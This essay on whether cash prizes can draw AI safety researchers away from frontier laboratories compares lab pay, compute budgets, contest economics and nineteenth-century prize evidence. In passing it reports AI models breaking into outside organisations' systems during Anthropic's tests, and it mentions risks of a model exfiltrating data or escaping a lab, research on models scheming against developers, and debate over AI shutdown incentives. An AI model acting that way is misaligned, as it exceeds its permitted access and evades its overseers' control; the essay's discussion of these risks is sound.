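OpenAI's average equity awards seem to be at least as large as Anthropic's. OpenAI's UK accounts for 2025 list 110 staff, £87 million in pay and £168 million in equity, or about £790,000 of pay and £1.5 million of equity per person. If the pay figure excludes equity, the total is £2.3 million per person. The UK office may not be representative, since it could have an unusually high share of senior researchers, but The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee across the company.

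Base salaries are much lower. US employers must state the salary when they sponsor a foreign worker's visa. In a batch of these filings that Business Insider reviewed in 2025, salaries for technical staff averaged about $292,000 at OpenAI and $387,500 at Anthropic. The samples were small. The filings also leave out bonuses and equity, so they reflect a researcher's monthly income better than what the researcher would lose by leaving.

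Meta's reported offers are much larger. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few senior people got offers of this size, and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. Kabir reports that one researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion left after a year. Such packages normally depend on staying for several years, so the researcher may have received far less than the full amount.

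These offers reflect pay at the top of the market, where perhaps a few dozen people work. They are a poor guide to an ordinary safety researcher's pay, and no laboratory publishes an average for its safety staff alone.

### The cheaper pool outside the laboratories

People who work on AI safety elsewhere usually earn a fraction of these sums. Hashim's figures for US professors show the gap in philosophy and the social sciences, though computer science professors may earn more. The UK AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000. That is high for a British government job but a small fraction of what an OpenAI employee in London costs.

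Laboratories also pay some outsiders much less than their own employees. Anthropic's fellowship programme, which supports people doing safety research for about four months, offered $3,850 a week in its call for 2026, or about $200,000 a year, with no equity. The average Anthropic employee costs more than six times as much. Equity accounts for most of the gap, though benefits, taxes and senior staff also contribute.

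### Compute costs several times as much as staff

Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense. The company spent $7.33 billion on it in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That is about $20 million a day on compute.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. The 2026 figure averages just under $50 million a day.

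Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the same period in 2025, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, or $107 million a day.

Anthropic's compute spending also rose steeply between January and June, which the half-year average doesn't show. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Revenue that quarter was $11.56 billion, so compute must have cost about $5.6 billion. This puts daily spending at about $38 million in the first quarter and $61 million in the second.

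In the third quarter, compute cost nearly six times as much as personnel. Annualized compute spending was about $7.4 million per employee. By this measure, a researcher's access to chips is worth much more than their pay, though most of those chips are not available for any one person's ideas.

Anthropic's reported losses are a bad guide to its spending on staff and compute. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so they become more valuable as the company does, and under accounting rules the company records that increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes these changes, was $693 million.

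OpenAI spent more than Anthropic in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an online newsletter by capefearadvisors, summarises OpenAI's audited accounts for the year, which leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The payments to Microsoft averaged roughly $46 million a day, more than twice Anthropic's daily compute spending that year. They are only a rough proxy for OpenAI's compute spending, because OpenAI may pay Microsoft for other things and also buys computing capacity elsewhere.

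OpenAI has raised its projected spending on computing power to around $750 billion through 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. If the projection covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, the average is about $410 million a day. OpenAI could still revise the projection, and its investors may not finance all of the spending.

### Research and training against serving customers

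Not all of this compute goes into building new models. Anthropic also uses chips to answer its customers' requests. Tom's Hardware works out the split by combining figures from the prospectus with its own estimates:

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $119 million | $640 million |
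| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

About two-thirds of the total in 2026 went to training, research and internal use, up from about half the year before. This portion, the most relevant to safety research, came to about $33 million a day. Some of it paid for employees' everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so not all of it was research spending.

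Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool. It has more demand from customers than it can serve, so chips used for research could often be earning money instead. An experiment can therefore cost the company more in lost sales than what it pays for the chips.

### Commitments for the next decade

Anthropic has committed to spending much more in future. Its amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, or about $190 million a day.

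Other reports give different totals, largely because they draw on different drafts and count different contracts. The Los Angeles Times reported $518 billion in September, based on a leaked draft. The Wall Street Journal counted more than $475 billion in capacity agreements in the October filing, and more than $750 billion with chip leases included. A later Barron's article carried by Mint gives $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment.

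Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Its agreements with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaks the contract.

### How long a purse would run a laboratory

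A $10 million purse would cover about five hours of Anthropic's compute at $50 million a day, or just over two hours at the third-quarter rate. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts, including the $250,000 median for AI safety prizes, the $30.9 million AI Cyber Challenge and the $50 million threshold in US law.

| Purse | All compute, first half of 2026 | All compute, third quarter of 2026 | Training, research and internal use only, first half of 2026 |
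|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 minutes |
| $1 million | 29 minutes | 13 minutes | 44 minutes |
| $10 million | 4.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 7.3 hours |
| $30.9 million | 15 hours | 7 hours | 23 hours |
| $50 million | 24 hours | 11 hours | 37 hours |

These times will get shorter if spending keeps rising. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion over the coming year, and at that rate $10 million would last about an hour and a quarter.

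The table understates what prize money can do, because a sponsor who wants one more safety experiment has to pay only for that experiment, not for everything a laboratory does. It would be better to compare the prizes with what the laboratory already spends on safety.

### The share of compute that goes to safety

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposed that laboratories regularly report how they allocate compute, and it also released a snapshot of its own allocation. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and 12% of the compute used for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

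At the $33 million a day that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, that 6% would be worth very roughly $2 million a day. But July fell in the third quarter, when total spending was much higher. If two-thirds of it still went to the same uses, the safety share would have been worth more than $4 million a day. On these estimates, a $10 million purse would pay for roughly two to five days of Anthropic's safety compute, and the median purse would pay for one to three hours.

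This estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. One week may not represent a year, and the 6% applies to AI research, which is probably a narrower category than the one Tom's Hardware priced. The estimate also depends on the definition of safety. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which makes the 6% conservative, but an outsider might exclude some projects that Anthropic counts as safety.

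Compute is also an incomplete measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A team that spends months on a theoretical argument might use almost no compute. The share of Anthropic's researchers who work on safety could therefore be well above or below the 6% figure.

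In July 2023 OpenAI promised a much larger share, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to a new "superalignment" team that would study how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The compute was to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

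The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and none that it bought later. If a company's compute grows tenfold, 20% of the old stock is 2% of the new one. The pledge is therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of current research. More importantly, the 20% was a promise, whereas the 6% is a measurement, though Anthropic made it itself.

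### What one outside safety experiment costs

A useful safety experiment can cost very little compared with these budgets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. They used about $18,000 of compute over 800 cumulative hours. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

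The compute cost about $22 per agent-hour. At Anthropic's average personnel cost, a week of the two researchers' time would have cost around $50,000, so the agents, which were more successful, were also cheaper. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $18,000 on compute roughly every 15 seconds.

An outsider should expect to pay more than $18,000 for a comparable project. That sum excludes the time of the people who chose the problem, set up the agents and checked their work. It also covers only one successful project, and a research programme has to pay for failed ones too. The task had a numerical score that agents could try to improve, which many alignment questions lack. Anthropic also has its own supply of compute and may count it at a lower price than an outside customer would pay.

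Anthropic's fellowship terms allow a more realistic estimate. The 2026 call offered about $15,000 a month for compute on top of the weekly stipend. Over four months, one fellow would receive roughly $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in compute, or about $125,000 in total. A team of two would cost about $250,000, the same as the median AI safety purse. The estimate leaves out supervision and office space. Fellows also get advice from Anthropic's researchers, which an independent entrant would not.

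A serious outside experiment probably costs between $20,000, for a small project that mostly needs compute, and a few hundred thousand dollars, for a team working for several months. Some projects cost more. The average grant from the Alignment Project was about £450,000, and an experiment that required training a new model at frontier scale would cost far more than that.

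## How large must a purse be to redirect a researcher, a team or a laboratory?

An entrant who cares only about money will compete for a prize if the expected winnings exceed the cost of competing. Most people also care about other things, such as their reputation or the work itself, so a fuller entry condition is:

chance of winning × award + non-cash gain > pay forgone + equity lost + compute

Every term is in dollars, and the award equals the purse if one winner takes everything. The break-even purse is the smallest one that makes entry worthwhile on cash alone, with the non-cash gain set to zero. It equals the total cost divided by the chance of winning.

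If five Anthropic employees resigned to spend a year on a contest that they had a one-in-five chance of winning, they would give up $6.45 million, based on the company's average personnel cost of $1.29 million each. The purse would have to be about $32 million for them to break even before paying for compute, which is slightly more than DARPA offered in the whole AI Cyber Challenge.

Compute could add a little or a lot to this. If the team spent as much per person on compute as Anthropic allows its research fellows, $15,000 a month, its compute for the year would cost $900,000 and the break-even purse would rise to about $37 million. If each member needed as much compute as Anthropic buys per employee, the purse would have to be about $217 million.

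The table repeats the calculation for other entrants. The rows for Anthropic employees leave out compute.

| What the prize redirects for a year | Cost | Break-even purse at a one-in-five chance | Break-even purse at a one-in-fifty chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher on a fellow's stipend, with compute | $380,000 | $1.9 million | $19 million |
| One Anthropic employee | $1.29 million | $6.45 million | $65 million |
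| Five Anthropic employees | $6.45 million | $32 million | $323 million |
| Five Anthropic employees, counting unbooked share awards | $17 million | $85 million | $850 million |
| 1% of Anthropic's compute | $390 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |

Lost equity is the hardest cost to estimate. The fourth row is much higher because it adds the restricted stock units that the $1.29 million average excludes. Adding all of an employee's unvested shares to that average would count some of them twice, because the average already includes some equity. If the chance of winning is one in five, each additional $1 million of lost shares adds $5 million to the break-even purse.

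At the other extreme, a graduate student who gives up $10,000 of summer work for a one-in-ten chance at a prize needs it to be only $100,000 to break even on average. A one-in-five chance at the $1 million minimum prize in the AI Grand Challenges Act is worth $200,000, which would cover a fellow's stipend for a year or an average Anthropic employee's pay for eight weeks.

The last row shows what it would take to interest a laboratory's executives. Even 1% of Anthropic's compute, at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, costs about $390 million a year. A laboratory might have much better odds than one in five, but lost sales would add to its costs.

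### Caution, tax and employers' claims

These purses are too small for anyone who dislikes risk. Economists often model caution by supposing that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Take someone who would give up a year's pay for a one-in-five chance at a prize, and who has savings worth k years' pay. Staying in the job leaves this person with k + 1 years' pay, while losing the contest leaves only k. The break-even purse, measured in years' pay, is then:

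(k + 1)⁵ / k⁴ − k

For an employee who earns $1.29 million a year and has one year's pay in savings, the formula gives about $40 million, over six times the $6.45 million in the table. With two years' pay in savings it gives $17 million, and with ten it gives $7.9 million. A laboratory employee who has already sold a lot of shares may therefore be cheaper to attract than a colleague who earns the same but has saved little.

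Tax changes the break-even purse only if the prize and the salary are taxed at different rates. This can happen under a progressive income tax, because a prize arrives all at once and can push the winner into a higher band. A professor who pays 25% tax on a salary but would pay 40% on a prize needs a purse a quarter larger than if the rates were equal. The difference would be much smaller for a laboratory employee who already pays the top rate on most of their income.

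Someone who keeps a laboratory job and competes in the evenings avoids most of the costs in the entry condition, but may not own the results. Technology companies commonly require staff to sign over their inventions. California's Labor Code protects inventions that employees make on their own time with their own equipment, but not if they relate to the employer's business or planned research. A new alignment method from a frontier laboratory's employee would almost certainly be excluded. The employer could keep the method secret, or demand a share of the winnings for its consent. If it took half, the break-even purse would double.

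### How much work a purse can attract

So far the chance of winning has been fixed, but entrants can usually improve their odds by spending more. In a standard model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of all entrants' total spending.

Suppose an entrant spends x, its rivals together spend R, and the purse is V. The entrant's expected profit is:

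V × x / (x + R) − x

Spending one more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × R / (x + R)². It will keep spending until that gain falls to exactly one dollar. If there are n equal entrants who are indifferent to risk, they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. Substituting these gives:

- spending by each entrant: x = V(n − 1)/n²
- spending by all entrants: V(n − 1)/n

Together, n entrants spend (n − 1)/n of the purse, so they always spend less than it is worth. With five teams and a $10 million purse, each team spends $1.6 million. The total is $8 million, enough for about six person-years at Anthropic's average cost. Each team's expected profit is $400,000.

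Attracting more entrants raises total spending only slightly, and each entrant spends much less. If 100 equal entrants compete for the same $10 million, they spend $9.9 million in total, or $99,000 each, which is less than an average Anthropic employee costs in a month. A sponsor who needs a few serious teams may do better to limit the number of entrants than to advertise widely.

Under the model, the five-person team also requires a larger purse. At the $32 million break-even purse, each of five competing teams would choose to spend only $5.2 million, enough for four people instead of five. The sponsor would have to offer about $40 million to get every team to spend the full $6.45 million, and would get 25 person-years of work in return.

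All this assumes that somebody always wins. If the standard for winning has only a one-in-ten chance of being met, however hard people try, the expected purse and the spending both fall to a tenth. Five teams competing for $10 million would then spend $800,000 in total, about what one Anthropic employee costs for seven months.

### From $1 million to $10 billion

The next table converts purses of different sizes into staff time at $1.29 million a person-year and into compute at $107 million a day (Anthropic's third-quarter rate). Each column shows what the whole purse would buy if spent on staff or compute alone.

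| Purse | Person-years if entrants spent the whole purse | Person-years from five equal teams in Tullock's model | Days of Anthropic's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| $10 million | 8 | 6 | 0.1 |
| $50 million | 39 | 31 | 0.5 |
| $100 million | 78 | 62 | 0.9 |
| $1 billion | 775 | 620 | 9 |
| $10 billion | 7,750 | 6,200 | 93 |

A $50 million purse, the notice threshold in US law, would attract about 31 person-years of work. That is enough for a respectable research programme, and a government could conceivably pay for it.

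The larger figures for staff time are probably too high. A $1 billion purse would in theory attract 620 person-years, or about 12% of Anthropic's workforce for a year. There may not be that many people who could do useful work on a given alignment problem, and laboratories would raise pay to keep the ones they employ. Some of the purse would then go into higher pay for the same people.

### When entrants spend more than the purse

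In Tullock's model, entrants competing only for a purse of V together spend less than V. If winning also brings a reputation or contracts worth B, n entrants compete for V + B and together spend (V + B)(n − 1)/n. With five entrants, this exceeds the purse once B is more than a quarter of V, so a sponsor offering $10 million gets more than $10 million of work if winning brings over $2.5 million in other benefits.

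Overconfidence can also lead teams to spend more in total than the purse. If each of five teams believes it has a 40% chance of winning $10 million, each would be willing to spend up to $4 million, or $20 million in all. Their estimates add up to 200%, so some must be too high. Teams competing for the Ansari X Prize together spent about ten times the purse. Overconfidence may explain part of that spending, though non-cash gains could explain it too.

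A sponsor can't count on either effect to attract a particular person. Laboratory researchers already have prestigious jobs with better access to models than a prize usually provides, so apart from the cash, they may well gain less from entering than a student would.

### The case for a billion dollars

If ordinary purses are too small to compete with a laboratory, a sponsor could offer much more. OscarD suggests a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment". A varied panel of safety researchers would award it only if they agreed with high certainty that the problem was solved. Even a few billion dollars, paid only on success, would be cheap for avoiding the harm that a misaligned AI system might do.

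*Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of large prizes for results, argues that new industries form every year to pursue large sums. It predicts that a prize of comparable size would attract the founders and financial efficiency that have helped AI companies grow so fast. It also concedes that the people it attracted would focus on whatever the rules specified and might leave the field once they had been paid.

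Rethink Priorities published a rough estimate of how much research a billion-dollar prize would bring. Its author, who had no previous experience with prizes, spent about 16 hours on it in autumn 2022 and describes the result as very preliminary. The estimate starts from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems. It assumes that the prizes had attracted about 7 million hours of research over roughly 20 years, a figure reached by multiplying a guess about one problem by seven.

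The author's middle estimate is that an alignment prize would be one-fortieth as successful and attract 175,000 hours of work. If the sponsor pays out a $1 billion purse, that comes to about $5,700 an hour. An average Anthropic employee who works 2,000 hours a year costs about $645 an hour, so $1 billion would buy nearly nine times as much time at that rate. In the author's optimistic case, to which Rethink Priorities gives a 5% chance, the prize attracts 1.75 million hours at about $570 each, slightly less than the laboratory rate.

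The comparison with mathematics is weak, as the author accepts. On the same figures, people did an hour of research on the Millennium Prize problems for every dollar on offer, so most of them can't have been working for the money. The author also doubts that a $1 billion prize would attract many more submissions than a $100 million one. If the author is right, the sponsor could save $900 million and still get most of the work. Several smaller contests for different groups, such as mathematicians, engineers and philosophers, might do better than one large contest.

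A prize also attracts less work if it pays only for success. If alignment has a one-in-ten chance of being solved in time, five equal teams competing for $1 billion would supply 62 person-years of work instead of 620.

Entrants must also believe that the money will still be there when they win. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced a contest for essays about AI with top prizes of $1.5 million, but the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it collapsed before the contest closed. OscarD recommends setting up a prize through a reputable body with very little risk of bankruptcy. For an alignment prize that might take 20 years to win, the funder's solvency could matter as much as the size of the purse.

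### Who decides that alignment is solved?

The biggest problem with a billion-dollar alignment prize is deciding when to pay it. In a 2016 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues argued that a machine uncertain about what people want will have a reason to let them switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, objects that this reason disappears once the machine has learned all it can about human preferences. If researchers can't agree on whether a published proposal works, a panel that includes several schools of thought may never agree to award the prize.

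A lenient panel would be worse, because it might certify a method that later fails. A larger purse gives entrants more to gain from an argument that persuades the judges without being right. Rethink Priorities warns that entrants need to know what a winning proposal would require, beyond persuading a handful of alignment researchers. The author would delay a large contest until nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, the intended entrants like it and a determined sceptic has tried to find fault with it.

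Narrower problems are easier to judge. The FTX Future Fund's suggestions included working out everything that happens inside a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system from 2014. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends prizes for verifying claims about AI systems and their hardware. A consortium of government and industry would run these prizes with philanthropic money and give its partners access to test hardware. That access would lower the compute cost of entering and give judges something to measure.

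OscarD's verification proposal is more like an ordinary purchase. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for modifying data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A sponsor could promise to buy a set number of devices that do this, or pay for a working prototype that meets stated cost and quality requirements. A company can borrow more easily against guaranteed sales than against a one-in-five chance of a prize.

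The case for putting tens of millions of dollars into problems like these is strong, but the case for billions is much weaker until someone can write a rule for paying them out. In a comment on OscarD's essay, Austin goes further and argues that people who like prizes overrate the importance of a large purse. He thinks sponsors get more from pursuing potential entrants, giving quick feedback and making it cheaper to take part.

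### Reserving prizes for outsiders

OscarD suggests limiting some prizes to work done outside frontier AI companies, because cash will motivate independent, academic and non-profit researchers more. Tullock's contest model supports this. Suppose a frontier laboratory researcher who costs $1.29 million a year competes against an equally able outsider who costs $200,000, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the work. In the model, both spend the same amount of money, but the outsider's money buys more than six times as many hours, so the outsider does about 87% of the work.

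A good reason to exclude frontier laboratories from a prize is that they could enter papers their staff had already written and collect money that changed nothing about their work. Excluding them would leave more for people whose plans the prize might affect. The restriction would matter less if every entrant had to start from scratch, because an open prize would then mostly attract outsiders anyway.

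Restricting eligibility also has drawbacks. Laboratory researchers can study models that outsiders never see, and many good papers have authors from both groups. The sponsor would need rules for joint work, academics on company fellowships and employees who resign shortly before the deadline. I expect a simple rule would work best, with eligibility based on who pays the author's salary during the work.

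The pool of outsiders is also shrinking. Hashim lists three economists, Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, who recently left academic posts for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. A professor who earns $124,000 and could earn about $350,000 at a laboratory gives up about $226,000 a year by staying at the university. A prize with a one-in-five chance of success would have to offer about $1.1 million per year of work to close that gap. Such a purse is affordable, but it would not give the professor access to the newest models.

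### Paying scientists in advance

A sponsor who wants a particular person can avoid most of these calculations by paying that person directly. In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) proposed paying leading mathematicians, programmers and scientists about $5 million each to work on alignment for a year, whatever the results. He would let alignment researchers choose the recipients and would go as high as $1 billion if necessary. To keep employers happy, he suggested giving a university an endowment when paying its professor.

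A guaranteed $5 million is worth as much as a one-in-five chance at $25 million to someone indifferent to risk, and more to a cautious person. Guaranteed pay also buys full-time work. Rethink Priorities makes this argument for very large salaries, since a prize may get only ten hours of a researcher's spare time.

Yudkowsky, whom Colbourn quotes, doubts that the money would buy good alignment work. He argues that people who excel in fields with quick, clear feedback may do less well without it, and that neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment research from bad. Colbourn replies that someone should at least run the experiment. His examples are mixed. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, hired four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but all four continued work close to what they had done before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did move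 into alignment, after readers of his blog asked what it would take and OpenAI made him a serious offer.

Colbourn privately approached many people and organisations with the proposal, but nobody took it up. By the time he published it, he considered a worldwide halt to developing human-level AI more urgent.

Smaller payments in advance have already drawn people out of laboratories. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes Sampura Research, a non-profit that former Google researchers founded to combine human and AI oversight of models. It has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. That $6.5 million is almost exactly what five Anthropic employees cost for a year, and about a fifth of the prize that would attract them if they had a one-in-five chance of winning.

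### A prize for getting laboratories to inspect one another

The laboratory inspection prize instead pays an intermediary to persuade the laboratories. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says on its website that its sister organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp, is offering the prize for initiating "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" (ISPA) inspections. These would look for security risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or a model sending data out of its closed test environment. According to 杨, the organisers justify involving competitors by arguing that an AI system that escapes from one laboratory endangers the others as well as the public.

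Only $5 million of the $5–20 million purse is certain. Jaan Tallinn will give that minimum and up to $5 million more at a matching rate of 1:2 with other funders. If that means one dollar from Tallinn for every two from others, the other funders would have to contribute $10 million for the purse to reach $20 million.

Even the smallest possible purse is a lot of money for an auditing organisation. The fund's 2026 grant recommendations for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, total $315,000, about a sixteenth of that minimum. The full $20 million would pay for about four and a half hours of Anthropic's compute.

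The inspections could easily cost more than the smaller purse of $5 million. If two laboratories each lent ten people for three months, their time would cost about $6.45 million at Anthropic's average cost per employee. The lead auditor would have to negotiate a discount, find other money or run a smaller inspection. Each laboratory would also have to let a rival's staff examine its systems, and protecting trade secrets may be harder than paying for the time.

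The prize is nevertheless one of the better designed in AI safety. The sponsor has to check that inspections happen and make sure they are thorough, but it avoids much of the difficulty of judging alignment research. The money also goes to the party whose behaviour it can plausibly change. The prize is still small as a way of supporting the field in general, since the fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 grant round, more than three times the largest possible purse.

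Other efforts to open laboratories to outsiders do not depend on a prize. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits and develop standards for them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which an outside evaluator tested a model without showing Google the test prompts.

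Illinois has gone further with a state law that, from January 2028, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The companies will pay for the audits. A compliance audit may be much less thorough than an inspection done with a rival's help, but a law also applies to companies that would ignore a prize.

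### What moved laboratories in 2026

Laboratories moved far more staff in response to their own failures than any safety prize could have paid for. Anthropic reported in a post of 31 August 2026 that it had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

Employing 150 people at Anthropic's average personnel cost would take about $194 million a year, more than six times the AI Cyber Challenge's purse. A laboratory with a one-in-five chance of winning would need a purse of about $970 million to recover that sum on average. Reassigning the same people for only three months would cost $48 million, and the break-even purse at the same odds would be about $240 million.

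Not all of this counts as AI safety. Reliability and privacy are ordinary concerns for a software company, and the engineers may not have done any alignment research. But the episode shows how quickly executives can redirect people when they see a reason to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have driven away customers or brought new regulation. Avoiding those losses was probably worth much more to the company than anything a sponsor could offer.

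Pressure from competitors and governments may also have contributed to later changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made without needing a prize. Zvi's newsletter *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei set out proposals for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken towards them on its own. OpenAI agreed to allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company to assess its safety.

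### People who gave up the money

Some researchers have given up laboratory pay without a prize to replace it. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after raising concerns about the company's defence agreements, according to NDTV Profit. He objected that Google had licensed its technology to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, and in November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

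These people put a high value on leaving, so a sponsor would not have to replace their full pay. Someone who has already resigned might need only a fellow's stipend and compute, or about $380,000 a year. At a one-in-five chance of winning, the break-even purse is $1.9 million, less than a third of the purse needed to attract an average Anthropic employee with cash alone.

Resignations get a lot of attention, so people can easily overestimate how common they are. NDTV Profit reports that more than 1,100 researchers at leading laboratories signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development, which suggests that many people stay in the industry despite serious doubts about it. Some may believe they can do more good from inside, and others may not be able to afford to leave. A prize that pays only the winner, a year or more later, is little help to someone who needs an income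 soon.

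## Do entrants come for the cash or for the recognition?

SafeBench paid an average of about $2,500 per entry and still drew nearly a hundred submissions, so many entrants must have wanted something besides the expected cash. Historians and economists have tried to measure how much entrants value rewards other than money. Much of their evidence comes from the nineteenth century, when organisers offered medals alongside money for decades.

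### A century of farm machinery

The best records come from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held a show almost every year from 1839 to 1939. Brunt and colleagues collected details of 15,032 inventions that competed there and 1,986 that won awards. The society announced the prize money and medals for each kind of machine a year ahead. Its engineers then tested the entries, for example by trying out reapers on a working farm.

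The researchers sorted the machines into 12 categories and checked whether a category attracted more entrants or patents in years when it had more prize money or more medals.

| Outcome | Twice the prize money | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants, 1839–1939 | 7% more | 53% more |
| Patents, 1856–72 | Under 1% more | 12–16% more |
| Patents valuable enough to renew, 1856–72 | No clear effect | 23% more |

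The patent figures cover only the 17 years when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. If it had chosen booming fields instead, patents would have risen alongside the prizes even if the prizes had no effect. Over the whole century, neither money nor medals had a detectable effect on patents.

Taken literally, the first row implies that the society would have had to offer more than fifty times as much cash to match the effect of one gold medal on entry. But it often offered extra money along with a gold medal. Once Brunt and colleagues account for this, the estimated effect falls from 53% to 22%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In a different version of the analysis, which adjusts for the previous year's entries, the effect is 67% even after accounting for money. The society offered only 16 gold medals in the whole period, six of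 them for harvesting machinery, so a few unusual contests could easily change the result.

The finding on the number of prizes is more consistent. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought 23% more entrants, while raising their average value brought slightly fewer. Entrants apparently wanted an award they could advertise, regardless of its cash value. The typical cash prize was about a third of the selling price of one machine, and in 1848 the makers unanimously complained that even winners did not recover their expenses.

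This is encouraging for a sponsor who can't match laboratory pay, but the makers had machines to sell, and a prize helped to sell them. The society also spent heavily on trials to make its awards worth having. The trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, while the prize money offered averaged about £200 a show over the century. A sponsor who offers medals without similar trials should expect a weaker response.

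### Medals without money

Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied the awards at the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London. They found that US patenting for prizewinners rose by 40% after the exhibition relative to other exhibits. The result held after they adjusted for earlier trends and patent quality. They also made a similar comparison with technologies featured on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity for a promising field may explain much of the effect.

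These were recognition prizes, so the study cannot show whether cash would have worked better. The judges may also have picked the most promising technologies, and adjusting for past trends only partly corrects for that. If the effect is real, a sponsor could draw researchers to a subject without paying them. But the sponsor would need an audience, which the Great Exhibition had in its six million visitors.

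### The case against prizes

*Inventing Prizes* (Khan, 2015) provides some of the most direct evidence for the value of recognition, although Zorina Khan, the sceptic at the National Academies workshop, thinks historians have judged prizes too favourably. Manufacturers at many exhibitions could choose between a medal and the same value in cash. They typically chose the medal, which they displayed in magazines and on packaging. Medals became less useful to them once they had trademarks and mass advertising.

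Khan's main complaint is that prizes attracted the wrong inventions. The Royal Society of Arts, which began offering prizes in London in 1754, at first refused to reward anything patented. Inventors with valuable ideas patented them and ignored the society. When Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, the society gave its gold medal to a small improvement on it. Khan's *Prestige and Profit* (2017) matches several thousand of the society's prizes with patent records and finds that inventors of marketable items typically bypassed the prizes.

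Frontier laboratory researchers are in much the same position as those patentees. Their ideas already earn them salaries and shares, and their employers may not let them publish, so a small public prize will probably miss much of their best work. This may matter less in AI safety than it did for gas meters, because a method with no commercial value can still prevent harm.

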